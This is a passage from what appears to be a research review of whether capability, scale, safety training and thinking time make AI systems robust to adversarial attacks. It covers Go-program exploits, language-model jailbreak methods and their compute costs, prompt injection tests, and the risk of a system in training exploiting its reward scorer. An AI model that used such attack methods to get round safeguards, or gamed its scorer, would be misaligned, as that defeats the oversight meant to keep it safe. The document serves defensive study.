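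People transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy unaided. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat it when it started with nine free stones, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

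Tony Wang, a novice on the team, was among the amateurs who beat the adversary, winning by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to the project's page *Human games*, the match was not entirely fair because the adversary was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling him more accurately would have helped the adversary much, since its strategy does not even work well against every version of KataGo.

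Those versions offer a limited test of whether a program becomes more robust as it becomes stronger. A version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to simple programs that placed stones at random or around the edge of the board. The latest version lost at most 45% of its games to the edge program and did better against the others, so further training had removed some crude weaknesses.

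But the finished cyclic-adversary won less often against a very early version than against the latest one. Wang and colleagues think this is because the early version, like human beginners, plays many needless defensive moves, some of which happen to save the ring. The early version was not robust either, since the adversary had beaten it with different tactics earlier in training. The two versions had different weaknesses, rather than the stronger one simply having fewer of the same ones.

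### An independent measurement on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. The opponent they trained won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody outside the company could test the replica against people or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used indirect rating comparisons to estimate its strength as between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

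Subtracting the one half that perfect play guarantees turns these win rates, and those against KataGo, into lower bounds on exploitability:

| Program and search | Attacker's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero replica, no search | 90% | 0.40 |
| AlphaZero replica, 800 visits | 65% | 0.15 |
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 0.47 |
| KataGo, 10 million visits | 72% | 0.22 |

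These figures are only lower bounds, so AlphaZero's smaller ones don't show that it is more robust. Two teams found different exploits in different programs, which Gleave and colleagues argue is strong evidence of a flaw in the AlphaZero method itself.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original cyclic-adversary won none of 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

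In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences, allowing attackers the same access as before. They asked whether a defended program still made losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computing a successful attacker needed, and how quickly extra search helped. For each defence, the table compares two attacks, one that existed before the defence was complete and one trained afterwards.

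| Defended program | Older attack won | New attack won | New attacker's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of adversarial training | a few per cent | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

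Each attacker's cost includes any earlier adversary it started from, and each defender's includes its ordinary training.

**Training on constructed positions.** KataGo's developers kept training it, adding new ring positions as players found them, and this produced the December 2023 and May 2024 versions. Besides the ring attack in the table, Tseng and colleagues found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, using 6% as much computing as the defender. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training data, and the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring attack, which won 75% of games. They started from an existing adversary and needed only about 290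 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo.

**Repeated adversarial training.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. After nine rounds, KataGo won almost every game against the adversaries it had met, as long as it used some search. The next adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits, again with a ring. They also trained an attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions, using 5% of the defender's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the repeated training did increase the computing needed to beat KataGo at strong settings.

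The hardening also made KataGo weaker. The original program beat the hardened one in 66% of games with equal search, which implies a gap of about 115 rating points. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Because blocking a known attack takes relatively little computing, a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, but building that collection would take far more.

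KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits. After fine-tuning, the cyclic-adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The attacker used a lot of training compute relative to the new program, partly because the program had so little training. The fine-tuning alone took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the program.

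In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. It won 60.9% of its games against four KataGo versions, compared with 53.6% for a purely convolutional network. It also lost to the original cyclic-adversary 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4%, over 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. Average strength and resistance to this attack improved together. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, which would have been a harder test. Their result is comparable to the "older attack" column above, where every defended program looked nearly safe before someone trained an attack against it.

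### What carries over to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been an easy case for robustness. Attackers can make only legal moves. Strength and robustness conflicted in the data set of Tsipras and colleagues, but they need not conflict in Go, because perfect play provides both. The defenders also had a specific, known attack to stop, which people can explain to a novice. Even so, average play far above human level, combined with straightforward defences, was not enough to make the programs robust. This is a sound counterexample to the claim that enough capability brings robustness by itself, but it does not show how often a language model will fail or whether the next model will fail less often.

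The ring weakness may well be peculiar to these programs. Tseng and colleagues found it in a transformer too, so they suspect the cause is self-play, since playing only against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions. Language models learn from text by many people and would not necessarily have this problem, and game programs trained in other ways might not either. Both Go teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed specifically for unexploitable play, which have already produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego.

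The attackers also had the advantage of a target that never changed. The cyclic-adversary played about a million games against it. A chatbot's operator can watch for repeated probing and update the defences during an attack, but this protects less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and use it on a closed one. In Go, an attack developed against one program won only about 5% of games when used unchanged against another, but a person who understood the strategy could adapt it to the new target and win most of the time.

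Gleave and colleagues describe a risk that can arise without a human attacker. Many proposals for making AI systems safe use one system to score another's behaviour during training. The system being trained is rewarded for anything that scores well, including behaviour that exploits the scorer's mistakes. This closely resembles the Go experiments, in which a learner with unlimited attempts improved against a fixed network. Developers can retrain the scorer when they notice such behaviour, but KataGo's developers did much the same after each new attack, and the next attack still succeeded.

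## Experiments on model size and safety training

The Go programs that researchers attacked differed in many ways at once, so those experiments cannot isolate the effect of scale. Language models allow a cleaner comparison because developers release families of models that share a design and differ mainly in number of parameters.

Early results conflicted. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models were generally harder for testers to attack, but the correlation was weak and they compared only three sizes. Other researchers described "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse on particular tasks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested a far wider range of sizes, from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters.

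### Larger models without safety training

Howe and colleagues used two families of models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so they differ in size but not in training data. The Qwen2.5 models are more capable and were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, but their developers have disclosed less about the training.

The researchers turned these models into classifiers and trained each one on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks included telling spam from ordinary email, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. The researchers attacked only inputs that a model had classified correctly, so that ordinary mistakes would not count as a lack of robustness.

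Each attack could only add a short string to the input. The simplest attack tried up to 1,280 random strings. BEAST searched for an effective string without access to the model's internals. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the strongest of the three, used the internals. In the main comparison, it ran for two or ten rounds of search, depending on the task.

Larger Pythia models were much more robust on film reviews. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Differences in accuracy cannot explain the spam result, since the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unattacked emails correctly and the largest classified 99%. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on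 film reviews and on a task about harmful conversations, but not on spam.

The benefit of extra computing to the attacker was much more regular. If p is the attack success rate and K is the computing spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

p / (1 − p) = B × K^a

where B and a depend on the model, task and attack. Suppose a is 0.5. An attacker who spends 100 times more then multiplies the odds of success by 10, which raises a success rate of 0.1% to about 1%, or one of 50% to about 91%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra spending gained the attacker less. But there were exceptions, again including spam, where BEAST improved faster against larger Pythia models than against smaller ones.

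Howe and colleagues also tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, and GCG became less successful with each increase in model size. They believe safety training explains the more consistent trend, because larger models learn more from each training example. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the chat models also had a different task from the classifiers, writing answers rather than choosing a label.

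The researchers also attacked each chat model on a different set of requests, because they used only the harmful requests that the model had refused before any attack. The smallest model had refused about 56% of them and the largest about 98%. The largest was therefore attacked on many requests that the smallest had already answered, which probably makes the benefit of size look smaller than it is.

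### Adversarial training at different sizes

Developers rarely release a chatbot without safety training, so in practice the combined effect of size and safety training matters more than the effect of size alone. Howe and colleagues studied this by adversarially training their classifiers. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack as training went on.

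On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas KataGo's average performance fell when Tseng and colleagues hardened it.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness but more computing in total. The computing needed to train on one example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would have to learn from one-hundredth as many examples to use the same amount of computing. The actual reduction in examples was smaller than that. Adversarial training did not widen the gap between large and small models. Where large models started out more robust, they stayed ahead by about the same proportion.

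A defence has to work against attacks that the developer did not train on. The researchers therefore changed either the attack or the place where it inserted its text:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the input | BEAST at the end | Models of every size became more robust |
| Random text at the end | GCG at the end | Attack success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones |
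| GCG at the end | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No model reliably kept its robustness |

Larger models coped better when the strange text moved slightly, but not when it moved to the start of the input. The researchers ran that second test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the failure was consistent across sizes. A person would recognize strange text as the same trick whether it came at the start or the end of an email. The models had apparently learned something narrower, much as KataGo learned to handle the ring positions in its training data but still lost to new ones.

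### The offence-defence slope

Both sides can buy more computing, so Howe and colleagues asked how fast the attacker's costs rise as the defender spends more. Let D be the computing that a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computing that an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate on single inputs. The researchers plotted A against D on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line for each model size, which corresponds to

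A = c × D^s

The slope s determines which side gains when both increase their resources. If s is 1, doubling D also doubles A, and the balance stays the same. In the experiments, s was below 1 for every model size, so an attacker could keep up with the defender while increasing its resources more slowly. The slope was lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the defender had not trained against.

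If the slope is 0.5, for example, a defender who uses 1,024 times more compute forces the attacker to use only √1,024, or 32, times more. To force the attacker to use 1,024 times more, the defender would need about a million times more.

Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because c was higher for larger models. For the same amount of defence compute, a larger model took more compute to attack. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs more compute than the defender (A > D) as long as D is less than c². If c is 100, in some unit of compute, this limit is 10,000. If a larger model doubles c to 200, the limit rises to 40,000. Above the limit, the attacker again needs less compute than the defender. To keep the advantage, a defender would therefore have to keep making the model larger as well as training it adversarially.

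This prediction depends on the trend continuing, and the compute figures for attack and defense are not directly comparable. A defender trains the model once, whereas A is the compute used to attack one input. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker needs about 50 inputs on average for one success. However, GCG searched for a new string for every input in these experiments. Someone who found a universal jailbreak could reuse it for many requests, which would lower the compute per request. The slope might also change with a more compute-efficient method of adversarial training or with filters on inputs and outputs, which the researchers did not test.

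### How much computing a jailbreak takes

The classifier experiments measure how much compute an attack uses, but most tests of chatbots count attempts. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues argue in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that counting attempts hides large differences in compute. A model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails only on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate over ten attempts. An attempt can also take far more compute with one method than with another.

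They ran each attack for up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests and added up the computing it used, stopping early on any request where it succeeded. Their main measure is the lowest average computing per request at which at least half the requests have succeeded:

Compute to 50% risk = minimum average computing, over all step limits with a success rate of at least 50%

If the attack never reaches 50% within ten steps, the measure is infinite. The unit is the TFLOP, a trillion arithmetic operations.

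The researchers compared three attacks. GCG needs the model's internals and is expensive, because it evaluates many candidate strings at every step. The rewriting attack uses a second language model to revise the request after each refusal. The template attack puts the request into one of a few ready-made forms, which takes almost no computing beyond running the target. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 chat models, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets:

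| Parameters | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 TFLOPs (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The attack cost rose about 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates from the smallest model to the largest. A second set of 100 requests gave almost the same ratios, though some requests appeared in both sets. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives strong protection against expensive attacks and little against cheap ones.

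However, much of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size rather than greater resistance. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion. An attacker who needed the same number of GCG steps on both models could therefore use up to 15 times as much compute on the larger one. The extra compute is still an obstacle for the attacker, but it would exist even if the larger model were no better at recognising harmful requests.

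The 2.8-fold figure has the opposite problem, because it understates how fast the computing needed for the template attack grows with the size of the target. The total includes the computing used by a separate model with 8 billion parameters, which judges after every attempt whether the answer is harmful. The judge uses about the same amount of computing whatever the target's size, so including it makes the growth look slower. An attacker who reads the answers in person does not need a judge.

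The absolute compute figures are also doubtful. The paper's own formula and text lengths imply that a single judgement should take about 32 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 reported for the whole template attack on the smallest model. The success rates do not depend on the compute figures, and they support a weaker form of the same conclusion. Over ten steps, the larger model stopped about a quarter of the GCG attacks but only 6% of the template attacks.

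Attackers can also use less computation by preparing an attack on a small model and then using it on a large one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on the newer, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The strings worked on 15% of requests in the main set and 6% in the second. These rates are low, but the attacker did not need access to the larger model's internals.

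Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for only ten steps, whereas Howe and colleagues ran it for up to 128 rounds in some tests. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not adapt their attacks to the models' defences. The success rates they report are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Later training can undo earlier safety

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared versions of a single model, Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it in stages and released a version after each. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers to problems that a program can check. The attacks had these success rates after ten steps:

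| Version | GCG | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much more robust, but the later stages undid much of that improvement. The compute needed to reach 50% with the template attack followed the same pattern, rising from 9.2 to 52.4 TFLOPs after fine-tuning and then falling to 40.9 and 25.7. The final version was still more robust than the original, but it was the least robust of the three trained versions. It was also the most capable, so a developer who chose by capability would release the easiest of the three to jailbreak.

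Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training fitted the model too closely to a fixed set of examples that contained few attacks. They also suggest that rewarding correct answers may have weakened the model's tendency to refuse. They did not test either explanation. Size cannot be the cause, because all four versions have the same number of parameters. The template attack's success rate also varied far more with training than with size, ranging from 50% to 100% across the versions of Tulu 3 but only from 94% to 99% across the three sizes of Qwen2.5.

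Safety training also had mixed effects. Extra safety training by reinforcement learning reduced the rewriting attack's success rate against Qwen3 4B from 98% to 75% and the template attack's from 86% to 83%, but it raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. The training had used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that no person would write. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to this mismatch. Their explanation is consistent with the partial transfer between attacks in the classifier experiments.

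The protection was also uneven across subjects. Template attacks on the safety-trained model needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests. An average over all requests would hide this difference, and the model's stronger resistance to harassment requests does not protect against an attacker interested in cybercrime.

### Reward models, search models and image classifiers

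Studies of other systems help separate two easily confused questions: whether larger models are better at handling unusual inputs, and whether they are better at handling inputs chosen to make them fail.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Gleave and colleagues had warned that a system in training could exploit such a scorer. Tamber and colleagues took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly and edited the worse answer until it scored higher than the better one. They tested 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps.

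They applied this method to three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, which as far as they know had received no adversarial training. The first three rows of the table show how often the edits reversed the ranking. The last shows how often a good answer's score rose after the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence:

| Attack | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
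| Word pieces swapped using the model's internals | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Natural-looking word swaps | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the most robust to all three kinds of edit. The largest did about as badly as the smallest on those edits, and was the worst with unrelated sentences. This was a side result in a study mainly about training methods, and three models are too few to establish a trend, but it is a clear case of a larger reward model not being safer than a smaller one.

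Adversarial training had a larger and more consistent effect. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward models with and without a combination of four kinds of adversarial training. The combination cut the success rate of typing errors from 93% to 63%, and that of swaps using the model's internals from 95% to 65%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, at 62.9% against 63.3%. Natural-looking swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, so the improvement again depended on the attack.

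For image classifiers, size appeared to help much more. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The error rate on altered images fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. The largest DINOv2 model did best, misclassifying 10.3% of the altered images whose originals it had classified correctly. Among the four DINOv2 models, all trained on the same 142 million images, robustness rose with size.

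Most of the alterations that the paper calls attacks are closer to ordinary corruptions. Five of the six categories consist of random colour changes, two kinds of preset geometric mask, standard image corruptions such as noise, and artistic versions of familiar objects. Nobody searched for the change that would do the most damage to a particular model, so the result is mainly an average-case score on a harder set of images. Zimmerli and colleagues leave attacks that use a model's internals to future work.

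Other image studies did use such attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2024 study of small photographs by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, in which robust accuracy rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. Some of the remaining errors were on attacked images that also fooled people. A 2023 study by Naman Singh and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more robust on ImageNet. Both studies used adversarially trained networks, as did the experiments by Mądry and colleagues in which larger networks became much more robust.

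In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied search models that find documents by comparing numerical representations of their text. The models had 0.5 to 87 million parameters. Performance on unfamiliar subjects and kinds of document improved smoothly with size. Under deliberate attack, the trend was noisy for ordinary models and became regular only after adversarial training.

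The language and image results are therefore less contradictory than they appear. Larger models usually perform better on inputs that are unusual but not designed to make them fail. Size helps against deliberate attacks more reliably when the models have also been trained on attacks, and then mainly against attacks similar to those in training.

### What else changes with size

Developers tend to train larger models on more data, so the number of parameters and the amount of training data were correlated in the image study (0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the benefit of tenfold more data fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, while the benefit of tenfold more parameters fell only from 13.4 to 12.5. This analysis still does not isolate the effect of size, because the 36 models also differ in design, training method and data quality.

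The Pythia models offer the best control for training data, but they are old and had no safety training. The Qwen2.5 models are closer to current chatbots, but their training data probably varied with size. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the others on about 10.5 trillion. Robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. The researchers suspect this is partly because larger models wrote much of the Qwen2.5 training text, and that text could have passed some of their robustness on to smaller models.

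Safety training is even harder to hold constant. A large model will learn more than a small one from the same examples and number of training steps. One could count this as a benefit of size or of safety training. The distinction may not matter to a developer, as long as the safety training takes place. It matters for the claim that capability brings robustness by itself, because the clearest improvements with size appeared in models deliberately trained to resist attacks or refuse harmful requests.

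The models in these experiments are also much smaller than frontier models. The largest language model had about 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues stopped there because of the cost, although the Qwen2.5 family goes up to 72 billion. They did not adversarially train any model with more than 11.6 billion parameters. None of the studies varied thinking time.

Applying these trends to frontier models therefore requires a long extrapolation. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving both the robustness and the ordinary performance of a 7-billion-parameter search model by 10% would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times as much data. A model of that size would be roughly 2,000 times as large as the largest one used to fit their curves. The predicted advantage for defenders depends on a similarly long extrapolation and assumes that attackers will not find a method that improves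 faster with compute than GCG does.

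## Experiments on thinking time, attacker strength and repeated attempts

The experiments on size and safety training mostly varied how a model was built. After a model is released, the developer can still let it think longer before it answers, and an attacker can use a stronger model to write the attacks or make more attempts.

### Longer thinking under clear rules

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They varied how much working they asked for and did not train the models on any of the attacks, so any improvement in robustness would come from thinking time alone.

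In the simplest tests, the model had to solve mathematics problems and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text, and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. One attack grew stronger as the attacker supplied more text, but for any fixed amount, its success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. An AI attacker that had up to 25 attempts and could learn from each failure also succeeded less often when the model thought for longer. In a prompt injection test with web pages, the success rate reached zero in most settings as thinking time increased.

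As o1-mini did more thinking, the success rate of the "multiply by 7" attack rose at first, then fell. With very little thinking, the attack sometimes failed because the model could not carry out the attacker's instruction.

The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five thinking settings, without telling them which setting they faced. The testers found 20 successful attacks at each setting. The researchers then tried each attack at the other four settings.

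| Thinking setting | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of attacks from other settings that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers had to do twice as much work at the highest thinking setting as at the lowest, but the three settings in between were about equal. More thinking helped much less against these testers, who could adapt their attacks, than it did in the mathematics tests.

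### Where longer thinking failed

Zaremba and colleagues list several exceptions, the most important of which is requests for harmful help, where the rules are less clear than "ignore this text". The AI attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every thinking-time setting. It often removed the sign of bad intent from a request, and the model then gave information that has both harmless and harmful uses. They attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the model's own policy, since the answers may not have broken any rule. This is a fair account of the model's behaviour, but an attacker who gets useful information has still succeeded.

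An attacker can also target the thinking itself. One prompt made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview mostly resisted. A developer could monitor for unusually short thinking. However, at all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in typical cases. The researchers suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Harder cases might also cause both long thinking and failure.

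Finally, attackers with access to a model's internals could insert numerical vectors that ordinary users cannot enter. More thinking time helped against limited versions of this attack, but with enough unrestricted vectors the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

### When extra thinking pays

Extra thinking time also helped little against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most thinking shown for a version of o1 with vision cut the success rate of one set of altered images only from 46% to 39%. The paper's proposed explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra computing at the time of use helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. If a model cannot make sense of an altered image, more thinking will not help it apply its instructions to that image.

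To test this, they compared three related vision models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker had full access and changed an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The defender added an instruction to trust the text of the prompt over the image, and sometimes repeated the supporting text. These are the average numbers of steps the attacker needed, with changes of up to 64 steps on the 255-step pixel scale:

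| Adversarial training | No instruction | Supporting text once | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, as the hypothesis predicts. When the attacker was limited to changes a quarter as large, the lightly trained model also gained, from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. However, about two-thirds of the heavily trained model's gain came from adding the instruction at all rather than repeating it, and repeating text in a prompt is only a rough stand-in for thinking.

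Their tests with actual reasoning give more mixed support. On 200 altered images, asking for step-by-step working raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with no adversarial training, 9.5 with light training and 11 with heavy training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between 6.5 and 9.5 points is just six images. In a better test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of tokens of thinking only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Without this training, even a 90-billion-parameter model gained only half a point on altered images, compared with five points on the originals.

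### Replications on other models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the text experiments on 12 open models. They forced each model to stop or continue thinking at a set length, between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more thinking, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also kept a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. But thinking made little difference to how models handled plain harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. The attacks came from fixed test sets, so an adaptive attacker might have done better.

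The benefits also depended on hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker. Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer in injection tests of one 14-billion-parameter model. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of tests in which it stayed free of unwanted content fell from about 90% to below 20%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something it should not. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim: a secret key is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, but an injected instruction may do no harm if the model considers it and then ignores it.

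Results from 2026 show more benefit from thinking time for some harmful requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests that models had to piece together from a long text. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low thinking effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of its reasoning but brought a smaller gain than going from low to medium. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), high effort cut the success rate of a different attack on the same model to zero, although most of the models tested remained vulnerable at low effort. The paper attributes the improvement to models recalling their safety rules as they think.

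These results are compatible with the flat line for plain requests. Thinking can reveal that a disguised request is harmful, but the harm in a plain request is already apparent, so the answer depends on what the model learned to refuse. This is close to the RICH idea that thinking builds on what the model gained in training.

Tests of commercial systems need particular care because other things may change along with the thinking setting. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack succeeded on 14% of requests to GPT-5 at minimal effort, 23% at low effort and 0% at medium effort. But at medium effort, the system rejected most inputs with an error message before the model gave any output. *Jailbreak-Zero* suggests that a separate filter may be responsible, so the 0% result is weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

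Of the forms of capability tested, thinking time seems the most likely to add some robustness without training against attacks. It helps most when the model has a clear rule to follow and can recognise what it is looking at. Extra search had a similar but weaker effect in KataGo.

### Stronger attackers

The attacker can also become more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these models would carry out attacks. Each attacker used up to four methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the researchers kept the best method's success rate for each pair.

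They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Better-scoring models were better attackers, and most better-scoring targets were harder to attack. The gap between the two predicted the result:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) − 0.79

The log-odds of a share p is log(p / (1 − p)), and the two constants describe the median target. By this formula, an attacker that scores 80% succeeds on about 71% of requests to a target that scores 60%. If the two swap roles, the success rate is about 8%. If the attacker and target have equal scores, the success rate is 31%.

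A released model can therefore become easier to attack without changing, because attackers gain access to stronger open models. Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve. They represent a skilled person by a score of 89.8% on a multiple-choice test, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a target that scores 95%. This forecast is speculative because it assumes that the test measures a person's ability to find jailbreaks, and that people will keep using methods like the four in the study.

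The result for targets is the best evidence so far that more capable language models are harder to jailbreak, but newer models usually have both more capability and more safety training, so the effects of the two are again hard to separate. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, and the researchers excluded them from the general fit. Later Llama models were more capable but less robust. The researchers suggest that the early ones refused too readily or had received adversarial training. If so, safety training can outweigh a large difference in capability.

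The Go adversary is an even clearer exception because it is a weak player trained against a single opponent. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula might not cover specially trained attackers, though they note that current ones often work poorly on newer targets. The capability gap therefore predicts the success of general-purpose attackers but doesn't set an upper limit on the success of specially trained ones.

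### The chance of success after k attempts

A weak attacker can also make up for a lack of skill with persistence. Suppose that each attempt at one request succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the human tests on o1-preview, testers averaged 11.0 attempts per success when the model did the least thinking and 22.6 when it did the most, which suggests success rates of about 9% and 4.4% per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 99% chance of at least one success at the least thinking and a 90% chance at the most. The testers' attempts were not really independent, so these figures are rough, but halving the success rate per attempt clearly does little to stop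 a patient attacker.

A test usually covers many requests, and p differs between them. The average over requests after one attempt does not determine the average after 100. The table compares three imaginary models, all with an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt:

| Attempts per request | Every request breaks 1% of the time | 1% of requests always break, the rest never do | p varies widely between requests |
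|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 36% |
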